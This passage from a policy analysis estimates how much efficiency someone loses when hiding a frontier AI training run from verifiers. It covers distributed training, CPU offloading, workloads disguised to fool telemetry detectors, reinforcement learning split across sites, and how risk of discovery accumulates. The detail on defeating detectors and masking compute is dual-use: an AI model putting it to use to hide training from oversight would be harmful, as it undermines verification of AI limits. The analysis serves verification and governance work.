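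The public runs don't establish how large the penalty is when both the model and the number of replicas are large. The largest controlled comparisons used either four replicas of a 10-billion-parameter model or 128 replicas of a 178-million-parameter model. Covenant-72B used at most 20 replicas and had no matching baseline. A test with at least 100 replicas of a model with at least 10 billion parameters, alongside an ordinary run on the same text, would narrow the range far more than another small-model experiment.

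## Cost of offloading work and of imitating other workloads

The penalties described so far come from spreading a run over many sites. An evader can also try to hide training inside a monitored facility, either by moving part of the work to processors that the verifier does not track or by making the training look like permitted work.

### When a slower processor sets the pace

Engineers call moving work off the main AI chips offloading. Suppose a share s of the arithmetic goes to a processor that is r times slower. Even if everything runs at once and nothing waits, the run takes at least the largest of three times, each measured against training on the AI chips alone:

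- 1 − s, for the work that stays on the AI chips
- s × r, for the work on the slower processor
- data moved ÷ (bandwidth × original time), for the connection between them

*SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025) compares the speed of AI chips (GPUs) and ordinary server processors (CPUs) in three generations of NVIDIA hardware. The GPU was about 60 times faster than the CPU in the oldest, 136 times faster in the next and 330 times faster in the GH200, which puts both in one package. Offloading arithmetic to CPUs therefore slows a run more as AI chips improve. With a GH200, moving 1 percent of the arithmetic to the CPU would make a run take at least 3.3 times as long, and moving 10 percent would make it take 33 times as long. Replacing the 3,200 H100s that could reach California's threshold in a year would take about a million such CPUs.

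The penalty is less extreme for consumer graphics chips. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 30 trillion operations per second on an RTX 3090 gaming chip and at 264 trillion on a GH200. An evader limited to the gaming chips would need about nine times as many chips to match the speed of GH200s.

### Evidence from memory-saving research

Researchers usually offload because their model does not fit in GPU memory, not to disguise a training run. They keep the weights and the optimizer's running averages in the server's main memory and send weights to the GPU as it needs them. The CPU often applies the updates, which take only a few operations per parameter. The GPU still does nearly all the arithmetic, so the connection between it and main memory is often the bottleneck.

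*ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), which describes one such system, gives a formula for the resulting efficiency. For weights and gradients it becomes

efficiency = (tokens × bandwidth) ÷ (tokens × bandwidth + GPU speed)

Here "tokens" means the number of tokens a GPU processes each time the weights pass through it. In each training step, the weights cross the connection three times and the gradients once, which moves 8 bytes per parameter at 16-bit precision. The GPU performs about 8 operations per parameter for each token, including 6 for ordinary training and 2 for recomputing intermediate results to save memory. The number of operations per byte moved is therefore about equal to the number of tokens.

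The formula assumes that the GPU stops computing during transfers. If transfers and computing overlap perfectly, the GPU loses no time once the formula gives 50 percent or more. For an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed with a connection of 26 gigabytes per second, the formula gives 50 percent at about 15,400 tokens and 90 percent at about 138,000.

Offloading can therefore raise the smallest batch that a site processes efficiently. A site with sixteen such GPUs needs at least about 250,000 tokens per update with perfect overlap, but 2.2 million to reach 90 percent efficiency with no overlap. That is more than four times the 500,000 tokens assumed earlier, and it would cut the number of sites that fit within a critical batch size of 76 million tokens from about 150 to 34.

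Published speeds vary widely. The table includes results from *ZeRO-Offload* (2021), an early system. The last column compares each speed with an undisguised run at 40 percent of the GPU's peak.

| System | GPU | Parameters | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak | Speed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeRO-Offload | V100 | 10 billion | 30 | 24% | 1.7 |
| ZeRO-3 offloading, tested by Yuan and colleagues | A100 | 14 billion | 10 | 3% | 12 |
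| MegaTrain | A100 | 14 billion | 122 | 39% | 1.0 |
| MegaTrain | GH200 | 14 billion | 264 | 27% | 1.5 |
| SuperOffload without its optimizations | GH200 | 5 billion | 116 | 12% | 3.4 |
| SuperOffload | GH200 | 5 billion | 239 | 24% | 1.7 |

On the same A100, better software cut the penalty from 12 to almost nothing. Much of MegaTrain's speed comes from sending the next layer's weights while the GPU works on the current layer, and it ran 31 percent slower without that overlap. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* that standard offloading kept a GPU busy 63 percent of the time, compared with more than 80 percent without offloading. Their scheduling made training up to 1.68 times faster than standard offloading. A verifier who bases the penalty on older software will therefore overestimate it.

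Lian and colleagues found that offloading outperformed training on the GPU alone by up to 67 percent. The CPU applied updates while the GPU kept working, and offloading freed enough GPU memory to make recomputation unnecessary. But their comparison used a single GPU that was short of memory. An honest developer with a cluster would avoid that shortage by spreading the model over many GPUs, so the 67 percent gain is not evidence that offloading would give an evader an advantage.

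Mixture-of-experts models are harder to offload, and harder to synchronize, because every expert has to cross the connection. *OOM* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on four H100s. Each step took 8.48 seconds when all the experts' weights came from server memory and 5.02 seconds when some stayed on the GPUs. By the standard compute formula, the faster version ran at about 12 percent of peak speed, so it would take more than three times as long as an honest run at 40 percent. The batch was about 131,000 tokens, and a larger one would spread the time spent moving experts over more tokens.

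This kind of offloading does little to hide training from a verifier who monitors the GPUs, since the GPUs still perform the arithmetic. It matters more for limits based on memory. Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on one GPU with 1.5 terabytes of server memory, whereas the GPU memory of sixteen H100s holds at most 80 billion parameters. The memory limit that Rahman recommends for unregistered sites would therefore have to cover server memory too.

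### Mixing training with other work

If chips spend a fraction f of their time on training, and train at normal speed during that time, the run takes 1/f times as long. With f at 20 percent, a 100-day run takes 500 days. Oversight would have to limit f to about 9 percent to stretch the run to the three years that Seferis and Fist consider effectively safe. The 1/f slowdown is the same loss as the cover term in the penalty formula, so an analyst should count it only once. If the disguise also slows the training itself to a fraction v of its normal speed, the run takes 1/(f × v) times as long.

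A company with paying customers may not lose much even when the factor is large, because it can fill the other 80 percent of its chip time with their requests and earn money from it. A run can also be large when f is small. Five percent of the time on 100,000 H100s, at 40 percent of peak speed, amounts to 6.3 × 10^25 operations in a year, six times the European threshold. A verifier therefore needs to limit the total amount of hidden training as well as its share of the facility's work.

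### What energy use reveals

Energy use can limit how much training an evader can disguise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training on a token takes about three times as much energy as inference on it with the same model, because of the backward pass. An evader can spread that energy use over more time or more chips, but can reduce the total only by training less.

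Suppose a facility used enough energy to run its declared model on 300 billion tokens, and the verifier can confirm that customers' requests account for 240 billion. The unexplained energy would cover inference on another 60 billion tokens, or training a model of the same size on at most 20 billion. This limit depends on the accuracy of the verifier's figures for energy per token and for the work customers received.

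The threefold difference applies per token. A fully loaded GPU may draw similar power during training and inference, but it processes a third as many tokens when training. From power readings alone, an observer cannot distinguish training a model from running inference on one three times as large. Inference can also use more energy than expected from its arithmetic alone, because a GPU that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

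Rahman and Tajdari found a similar overlap in arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a GPU performs for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. Of 286 non-training configurations they tested on one type of H100, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Their detector therefore also tracks how power, memory use and other readings change over time.

### How well a detector finds disguised training

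Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, including 421 runs of disguised training. Their detector takes nine standard readings from each GPU once a second, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, without access to the code, the training data or the model. Using 30 seconds of readings at a time, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed 1.1 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work as training.

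Over five rounds, the pair then designed new disguises against the current detector and retrained it on the results. To simulate a disguise new to the verifier, they left one type out of the retraining and tested the detector on it. Detection averaged 95.2 percent, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the detector's inner workings. Disguised training on several GPUs was detected most often, at least 99.6 percent of the time.

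Disguises made with knowledge of the detector were much harder to catch. The detector initially caught as few as 6 percent of some types. After retraining on related examples, it caught 43 percent of one unseen type and 87 percent of another. It caught every case of a disguise it had trained on. A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its detector secret and update it often.

The tests covered at most eight GPUs in a single server, so they do not show how detection would work on a run with thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because their GPUs communicate so much. This is less certain for low-communication training across servers, which they did not test. Their results also assume that the evader cannot falsify the readings. If the evader owns the chips, preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware.

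### False alarms in a large fleet

A 3 percent false-positive rate is a serious problem when most chips are doing permitted work. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 GPUs are secretly training. At any moment, the detector would correctly flag about 989 of them and wrongly flag about 3,030 of the others, so three out of four alarms would be false. If the evader used the disguise that the detector catches only 43 percent of the time, seven out of eight alarms would be false. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, more than 97 percent of alarms were correct, but about 62 percent of their runs were training.

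Checking 100,000 GPUs every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, would produce about 8.8 million false alarms a day if all of them were doing only permitted work. If these alarms occur at random, the verifier can eliminate almost all of them by investigating only GPUs that the detector flags for most of the day. But if the detector consistently misclassifies certain kinds of permitted work, the same 3,000 or so GPUs would stay flagged however long the verifier waited. The published error rate does not show which of these is the case.

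Judging whole jobs instead of single GPUs would reduce false alarms, because a large training run should set off alarms on many connected chips at once. The verifier could also require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more training. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect some legitimate jobs than miss a training run, and they assume that false alarms would be a small burden because few companies can afford frontier training. That is reasonable if one inspection can clear a job running on thousands of chips, but not if an inspector has to examine each chip separately.

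### The missing measurements of imitation

A detection rate does not show how much training an evader gives up to avoid detection. Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much their disguises slowed training. They conclude that the losses would make disguise uneconomic at frontier scale, but they infer this from the energy argument and the time lost to other work. They leave the penalty for evading a known detector to future research.

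The one overhead measured was power use outside the GPU. On a desktop computer, it was 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under some of the disguises. A verifier who meters the whole machine could detect that difference, but it does not measure how much slower the training became.

To measure the penalty, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the disguise on the same chips, compare how long each run took to reach the same loss, and report the detection rate at the disguised run's speed. Until someone does this, an analyst can estimate the slowdown as 1/f where f is known, but should treat any further slowdown as unknown instead of assuming it is zero.

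Hidden cryptocurrency mining is partly comparable to a disguised training run. Miners who break into other people's computers earn money in proportion to the guesses they make at a mathematical puzzle, so running at a fifth of full speed cuts their expected income to a fifth. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019), Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues built a detector that identified mining almost perfectly from five seconds of processor readings. They argued that miners could evade it only by slowing down or by running extra computations alongside the mining, either of which would reduce profit, but they did not measure by how much.

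Real miners accept that loss. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that miners deliberately limit their processor use, sometimes to below that of ordinary programs, which defeats detectors that look only for heavy use. One family of mining software ran undetected for two years. The paper's own detector, which looks at how programs interact with the operating system, scored 96 percent at identifying affected machines and 92 percent at identifying the mining programs, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The paper also reports that hiding makes mining less efficient, again without a figure.

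The comparison supports the 1/f rule but provides little evidence about deterrence. A miner using stolen computers profits at almost any speed and has no deadline, whereas an evader that pays for its chips and competes with other developers has more to lose from a slow run.

There is even less evidence on imitating scientific computing. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguises that made training resemble scientific calculations or mining. A detector trained only on undisguised work caught 18 to 27 percent of them, and 99 percent after training on other disguises. These are again detection rates and don't measure lost speed.

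Seferis and Fist argue that an evader imitating a simulation can add work on top of the training but cannot reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that the training needs. The argument is sound for compute. It is weaker for speed, because a patient evader can train more slowly, and for bandwidth, because low-communication methods need far less of it. The argument also doesn't show how much extra work a convincing imitation would need. If the imitation took a tenth of the total chip time, the run would need about 1.1 times as much chip time as the training alone, and if it took nine-tenths, the run would need 10 times as much. No published measurement narrows that range.

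## Why estimates for pretraining do not carry over to reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Nearly all the penalty factors so far come from pretraining, in which replicas must combine updates to the whole model. Much of the reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning that follows is easier to spread over separate sites, so an analyst who applies a pretraining factor to every phase will usually overestimate the penalty.

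### How reinforcement learning divides the work

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one, for example by running tests on code. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely and the rest less likely. It sends the new weights to the machines that generate answers, and the cycle repeats.

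Generating answers is inference, so the machines that do it just receive new weights and return text and scores. Only the machines that compute the updates have to exchange gradients.

In reinforcement learning, generating answers often takes most of the compute. Generating a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it but, as Epoch AI notes, more chip-hours, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory. Developers also discard many of the answers. With GRPO, a group of answers to the same problem provides no training signal if they all get the same score.

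*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly declared run by Prime Intellect that used this division of labor. Volunteers' machines generated answers, and a central cluster trained QwQ-32B, an existing 32-billion-parameter model, on them. More than 800 nodes contributed, according to Epoch AI. Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training. Because generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on one, this implies that the machines generated 12 to 14 tokens for every token used in training. The ratio of generation compute to training compute therefore depends heavily on how much the developer discards.

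Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights to the nodes took 14 minutes on average, and each training step took about 22 minutes. The training chips were rarely idle because they trained on answers from older versions of the model while new weights were being sent. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8. Its scores rose by less on three other benchmarks and fell on a fifth. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ had already received. Without a matching run in one cluster, these scores cannot be used to measure how much the split reduced learning.

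### The cost of sending new weights

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, give a condition for keeping the central cluster busy when other machines generate the answers. If the cluster sends out new weights every k training steps, the condition implies that those machines need more capacity than they would if weights arrived instantly, by a factor of

generation penalty = 1 ÷ (1 − sending time ÷ (k × step time))

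The formula assumes that generation stops while weights are being sent. In the ECHO-2 tests, sending took about 24 minutes and a training step about 27. Sending new weights every two steps would give a penalty of about 1.8. Sending them every five steps would reduce it to 1.2, but the model would learn from older answers.

Sending less data reduces the penalty without that drawback. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that each update leaves about 99 percent of the weights unchanged once they are rounded to 16 bits. In a live run over the public internet, this reduced the data sent per update for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes, with no loss of accuracy in the weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a reduction of about a hundredfold. A reduction of that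 size would bring the generation penalty in the ECHO-2 example below 1.01. The saving depends on the very low learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, so it may not carry over to pretraining.

Spreading out generation can save money. ECHO-2 reached the same accuracy as training in one data center at 33 to 36 percent lower cost. Its remote machines used consumer chips that rented for $0.35 an hour, compared with $3.06 for the data-center chips. An honest developer could rent the cheaper chips too, so estimates of the cost of an honest run should include this saving. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, ECHO-2 was only 4.6 percent cheaper than a baseline that also separated generation from training but used an idealized local network. ECHO-2 used 76 consumer chips for generation in that test, while the baseline used 10 H100s. The penalty for an evader would therefore depend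 heavily on whether they were short of money or chips.

### How old the weights can be

The model has usually changed between writing an answer and being trained on it. Engineers call this lag staleness. If it grows too large, the updates push the model in the wrong direction and training can collapse.

| Run | Parameters | Age of the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, main run | 32 billion | 2 steps | Scores improved, no matching baseline |
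| INTELLECT-2, preliminary test | 1.5 billion | Up to 4 steps | Matched training without a lag |
| ECHO-2 | 8 billion | Up to 6 steps | Within about 5 percent of training without a lag |
| ECHO-2 | 8 billion | Up to 11 steps | Unstable |

INTELLECT-2's main run updated the weights eight times per step, and ECHO-2 updated them twice. A lag of two steps in INTELLECT-2 is 16 updates, while ECHO-2's lags of 6 and 11 steps are 12 and 22 updates. An analyst should compare lags in updates rather than steps, although the tolerable lag also depends on the size of each update.

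Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, found that the largest stable learning rate for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of updates between synchronizations. Doubling the interval would roughly halve that rate. If each update then achieves half as much, the run needs twice as many updates. This estimate is pessimistic because it applies only to a run already at its stability limit, and because the experiments used plain GRPO without corrections for staleness. However, lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed a collapse, so a short test can miss a harmful lag.

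Undisguised reinforcement learning runs often have a lag between generating attempts and training on them. A few attempts take far longer than the rest, and waiting for them all leaves chips idle. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a declared model whose developers avoided this by letting generation and training run independently, with a limit on how out of date the attempts could be. Only the additional lag caused by distance counts toward the penalty of disguise.

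Splitting the updates between trainers is harder than splitting generation. Miahi and Belilovsky applied DiLoCo to reinforcement learning with four trainers and models of up to 7 billion parameters. The results were close to ordinary training in most cases, but the longest stable interval between exchanges was four to eight steps, far below the 30 to 500 common in pretraining. They estimate that even with compressed updates, the 7-billion-parameter model would need about 2.6 Gbps between trainers to reach 90 percent utilization, compared with 0.2 Gbps for sending weights to the machines that write answers. Both estimates assume 50 seconds of computing between transfers.

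### Training only a small set of added weights

Developers can fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. The machines doing the training then exchange gradients only for the added weights, and machines that already hold the original model need only the latest version of those weights.

*Train High, Ship Low* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026) used LoRA on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The added weights took up 139.5 megabytes, about a twenty-fourth of the full model at 16-bit precision. Compression cut the traffic to 1.6 percent of that, but average accuracy on logic puzzles was 45.7 percent, compared with 48.6 percent when the added weights were sent in full. With twice as much compressed traffic, accuracy was 47.5 percent, and the gap from the uncompressed result was within the variation between runs.

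LoRA reduces compute much less than traffic. The chips still run every token forward and backward through the whole model, skipping only the gradients for the frozen weights, which saves about a third of the training arithmetic. LoRA can also limit what the model learns. Li and colleagues note that very small added matrices are enough for some reinforcement learning but inadequate for some supervised fine-tuning and continued pretraining. A penalty measured on an easy task would then be misleading for a harder one, because extra compute may not make up for matrices that are too small.

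Reinforcement learning and LoRA fine-tuning weaken the case for verifying training through network traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a prototype that limits traffic between groups of chips. It states that the difference between training and inference holds mainly for pretraining that updates all the weights, and that such limits "may not be effective" against reinforcement learning or LoRA. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither method and leave open whether reinforcement learning under such limits would produce significant gains in capability. Until someone tests them, an analyst should not assume that the limits impose as large a penalty on later phases of training as on pretraining.

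### Estimating each phase separately

The analyst should estimate a penalty for each phase and weight it by that phase's share of the honest baseline's compute:

total penalty = (pretraining share × pretraining penalty) + (reinforcement learning share × reinforcement learning penalty) + (fine-tuning share × fine-tuning penalty)

The shares must come from the honest run. The least efficient phase makes up a larger share of a disguised run, so using the disguised run's shares would count that phase's inefficiency twice. The same formula gives the delay if the analyst uses each phase's share of calendar time and its slowdown.

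Reinforcement learning needs a separate estimate that weights the penalties on generation and updates by their shares of compute. INTELLECT-2 used four-fifths of its compute for generation. At that ratio, a penalty of 1.2 on generation and no penalty on updates give a penalty of about 1.2 for the whole phase. If the model were so large that the updates also had to be split, at a penalty of 4, the phase penalty would rise only to about 1.8.

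The table combines a reinforcement learning penalty of 1.2 with two of the pretraining penalties calculated from Rahman's simulations, and leaves out other fine-tuning.

| Reinforcement learning's share of honest compute | Total if the pretraining penalty is 4.3 | Total if the pretraining penalty is 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.3 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 1.8 | 3.1 |

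The pretraining estimate is still a good approximation for the whole run at a share of 10 percent, but at 80 percent it is more than double the correct value.

The calculation should cover only the phases the evader has to carry out. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on Kimi K3, an existing model with 2.8 trillion parameters. This training raised scores by 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, although Kimi K3 had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. For a project that starts from an existing model, the calculation should leave out the pretraining term, and the shares of the remaining phases must add up to one.

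"Equally good" also needs a different test in these phases, because pretraining loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the figures Kaplan published, lists nearly the same pretraining loss for both models but capability index scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 142.5 for o1. An analyst therefore has to compare how much compute the disguised and honest runs need to reach the same score on the same tasks. Converting ECHO-2's 5 percent difference in results into a compute penalty would require a curve of scores against reinforcement learning compute.

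### How large the reinforcement learning share is

Reinforcement learning's share of compute has grown quickly, so older estimates are a poor guide. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on it as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. By January 2026, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributed major capability gains to increased reinforcement learning compute and reported that the labs were intensely focused on scaling it further.

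At least one developer appears to have used more than half of a model's training compute after pretraining. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining the base model. This is a secondhand report on a company blog, and a specialized coding model may not be typical of frontier labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among the figures the company wants to make public. A verifier would need those figures broken down by training phase, for the same model as the suspected run. Without them, the evidence supports only a range for the share of compute used after pretraining, and that range extends above 50 percent.

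A small share of compute can still account for much of a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training methods differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, with reasoning training as the main example. If reinforcement learning takes 10 percent of the compute but supplies the skill that worries the verifier, a total penalty of 4.0 is a poor measure of how hard that skill is to acquire in secret. The analyst should then report the penalty of 1.2 for reinforcement learning alongside the total.

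Post-training can require substantial resources even when the penalty for disguising it is low. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, much as pretraining was in early 2023. An evader would need nearly the same resources as an honest developer, so limiting the compute an evader can hide may help a verifier more than making the hidden compute less efficient to use.

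## Extra chips or extra time: which penalty matters to whom

An evader can absorb a penalty factor of 4 by using four times as many chips, training for four times as long, or combining more chips with more time. Companies, states and small groups differ in how many chips and how much time they can spare, so the same penalty may stop one of them and barely slow another.

### Where the exchange breaks down

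Extra chips shorten a run only while the model can learn efficiently from larger batches. If the number of chips grows with the batch size B, each step takes the same time. Under the trade-off formula from McCandlish and colleagues, the length of the run is then proportional to 1 + B_crit ÷ B, where B_crit is the critical batch size. Suppose the honest run uses batches of 25 million tokens and B_crit is 76 million. Tripling the batch size then halves the length of the run, but no batch size can shorten it much more than fourfold. An evader whose links slow every step fourfold would need batches of more than 7 billion tokens to recover all the lost time.

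Slow links also limit what extra chips can do, because adding sites does not make the exchanges between them any shorter.

Training for longer avoids both problems, since the batch size and the number of sites stay the same. An evader could make up for almost any penalty this way, except the overtraining that limited memory can force. But a longer run also gives rivals more time to overtake the model before it is finished, and gives the verifier more time to find the run.

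### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting beats training. They imagine a developer with a fixed deadline who must choose when to buy chips and start. Starting later gets better chips for the same money but leaves less time to use them. If chip performance per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline achieves

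compute = constant × L × e^(−g × L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. In a longer run, the loss from buying older chips outweighs the gain from using them longer. Better software and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to that of hardware, which gives the formula that Rahman uses:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is in years, and the rates for hardware, software and spending are the natural logarithms of their yearly growth multiples. For today's unregulated field, Rahman uses multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67 and give T = 0.375 years, or 4.5 months. For a strict treaty, Rahman assumes yearly growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent. The logarithms add up to 0.49 and give T = 740 days, or about two years.

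The penalty factor does not appear in the formula, because it reduces the compute by the same proportion whenever the run starts. A disguised run therefore has the same time limit as an honest one. If an honest run takes 100 days and the penalty factor is 4, the disguised run takes 400 days on the same chips. At Rahman's unregulated rates the limit is 137 days, so the evader can lengthen the run by a factor of only about 1.4 and needs 2.9 times as many chips to finish in time. Under the treaty, 400 days is well within the limit, so the evader needs no extra chips.

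Slowing the whole field thus makes slow evasion more worthwhile. Over 740 days, the same hidden chips can perform 5.4 times as many operations as in 137 days, enough to cancel a 5.4-fold penalty. Software accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining growth in Rahman's treaty case. If the treaty held software progress to 25 percent a year, the limit would rise to 3.2 years, and if it stopped all progress, as its drafters intend, the formula would set no limit. However, slower algorithmic progress also keeps a given stock of hidden chips less dangerous for longer.

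The penalty for exceeding the limit grows gradually. By the same formula, a run of length 2T ends with 74 percent of the effective compute that a run of length T would have achieved by the same date, and a run of length 3T ends with 41 percent.

### Which growth rates to use

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, slightly faster than Rahman's figure. Training costs are still growing 3.5-fold a year. These rates shorten the limit only from 4.5 to 4.4 months.

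Software progress is much less certain. In an earlier update of the longest-run estimate, Epoch AI used threefold growth a year, with a range of 2 to 6. The threefold figure may now be too low. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Some of that fall may come from additional compute, so it does not directly measure software progress. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) attributes the acceleration largely to OpenAI fixing its pretraining and applying two years of accumulated research at once, which would make it partly a one-time gain. An analyst should calculate the limit with both threefold and sixfold annual software growth.

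The spending term is also open to dispute. It assumes that a developer buys all its chips at the start and so benefits from waiting for a larger budget. A developer who can add chips during the run has less reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for this case in May 2026, which raises their limit from 6.5 to 10.2 months. Epoch AI's update omits spending for the same reason and gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

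The table applies these choices to the November rates. The first three columns of numbers are yearly growth multiples.

| Case | Hardware | Software | Spending | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 1.32 | 1.72 | 2.8 | 6.5 months |
| Rahman, no treaty | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| November 2026 rates | 1.49 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 months |
| November 2026 rates, faster software | 1.49 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 months |
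| November 2026 rates, chips added during the run | 1.49 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.1 months |
| November 2026 rates, spending left out | 1.49 | 3 | none | 8.0 months |
| Rahman, strict treaty | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 24 months |

Without a treaty, the limit is about 3.5 to 8 months. Whichever of the disputed rates is used, the limit stays well below the two years that Rahman allows an evader under a treaty.

Developers do not plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a forum post, compared the model with a dataset of 95 past runs. The chips were on average 2.5 years out of date, and shorter runs did not generally use better ones. According to the post, chips also keep their value after a run, so using many of them briefly costs less than the model implies. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which fits all but the shortest of Sevilla and colleagues'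 limits. Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late, but that it still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly while progress stays fast.

Recent training times are close to the lower estimates. According to gw, outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months. Epoch AI found that frontier training times had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach nine months around 2027 if the trend continued. The formula is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit on how long an evader will train than as a prediction.

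### How the risk of discovery accumulates

A longer run also gives the verifier more chances to find it. If the chance of discovery each month is p and the months are independent, the chance of discovery within n months is

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If we assume, only for illustration, that p, the monthly chance of detection, is 5 percent, the verifier catches 26 percent of 6-month runs and 71 percent of 24-month runs. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency aims in its modeling for about a 90 percent chance of detecting significant diversions of nuclear material. To match that, a verifier would need a monthly detection chance of about 9 percent for a 24-month run and 32 percent for a 6-month run.

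The evader risks detection even before training begins, because it first has to obtain chips, prepare sites and hire people. Six months of preparation would raise the two risks to 46 and 79 percent, which narrows the advantage of a short run. A short run can also fall between inspections. If inspectors visit a site once a year, a 4.4-month run has only about a 37 percent chance of being under way when they arrive.

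The formula overstates the risk of long runs if the verifier's access is uncertain. Suppose the verifier is equally likely to have good sources, which give it a 10 percent chance of discovering the project each month, or no sources at all. The average chance of discovery in the first month is 5 percent, but the risk over 24 months is 46 percent, compared with 71 percent if the chance were 5 percent every month. A project may go undiscovered for two years only because the verifier never had a way to find it. An analyst should therefore calculate the risk separately for good and poor access before averaging.

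A faster run also risks detection, because it needs more hardware at once. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP in one building would avoid the losses from splitting it. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would need about 22,000 H100s to finish in 4.4 months, or about 3,900 to finish in 740 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so the fast run would need about 28 megawatts and the slow one about 5.

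Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, which would include the fast run's facility but not the slow one's. Their conclusion rests on a single image classifier, which found every larger data center in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They also warn that deliberate effort could hide even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 10^25 FLOP, both runs would be too small for satellites to find reliably, so running faster would add little risk of satellite detection.

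An evader who splits a run needs more sites to finish it faster, and more people will then know about them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring and chip rentals, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that the evader could never be sure they would all stay silent. That argument is much weaker for smaller runs. Rahman's simulations, also from MIRI, use a few dozen sites at 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 5,000 at 10^26.

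How speed changes the total risk depends on where the risk comes from:

- Some risk grows with the length of the project, such as the chance that someone in its leadership talks. This favors a fast run.
- Some grows with the number of sites multiplied by the months they operate. Speed makes no difference to it, because four times as many sites finish in a quarter of the time.
- Some comes from setting up each site, through purchases and installation. This favors a slow run with few sites.

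The table shows a hypothetical run that would take 40 sites two years. It assumes a 2 percent monthly risk of discovery for the project as a whole and a 0.5 percent risk for each site set up. It leaves out the risk from operating the sites, which is the same in every row.

| Length | Sites | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 320 | 81% |
| 6 months | 160 | 60% |
| 12 months | 80 | 47% |
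| 24 months | 40 | 50% |

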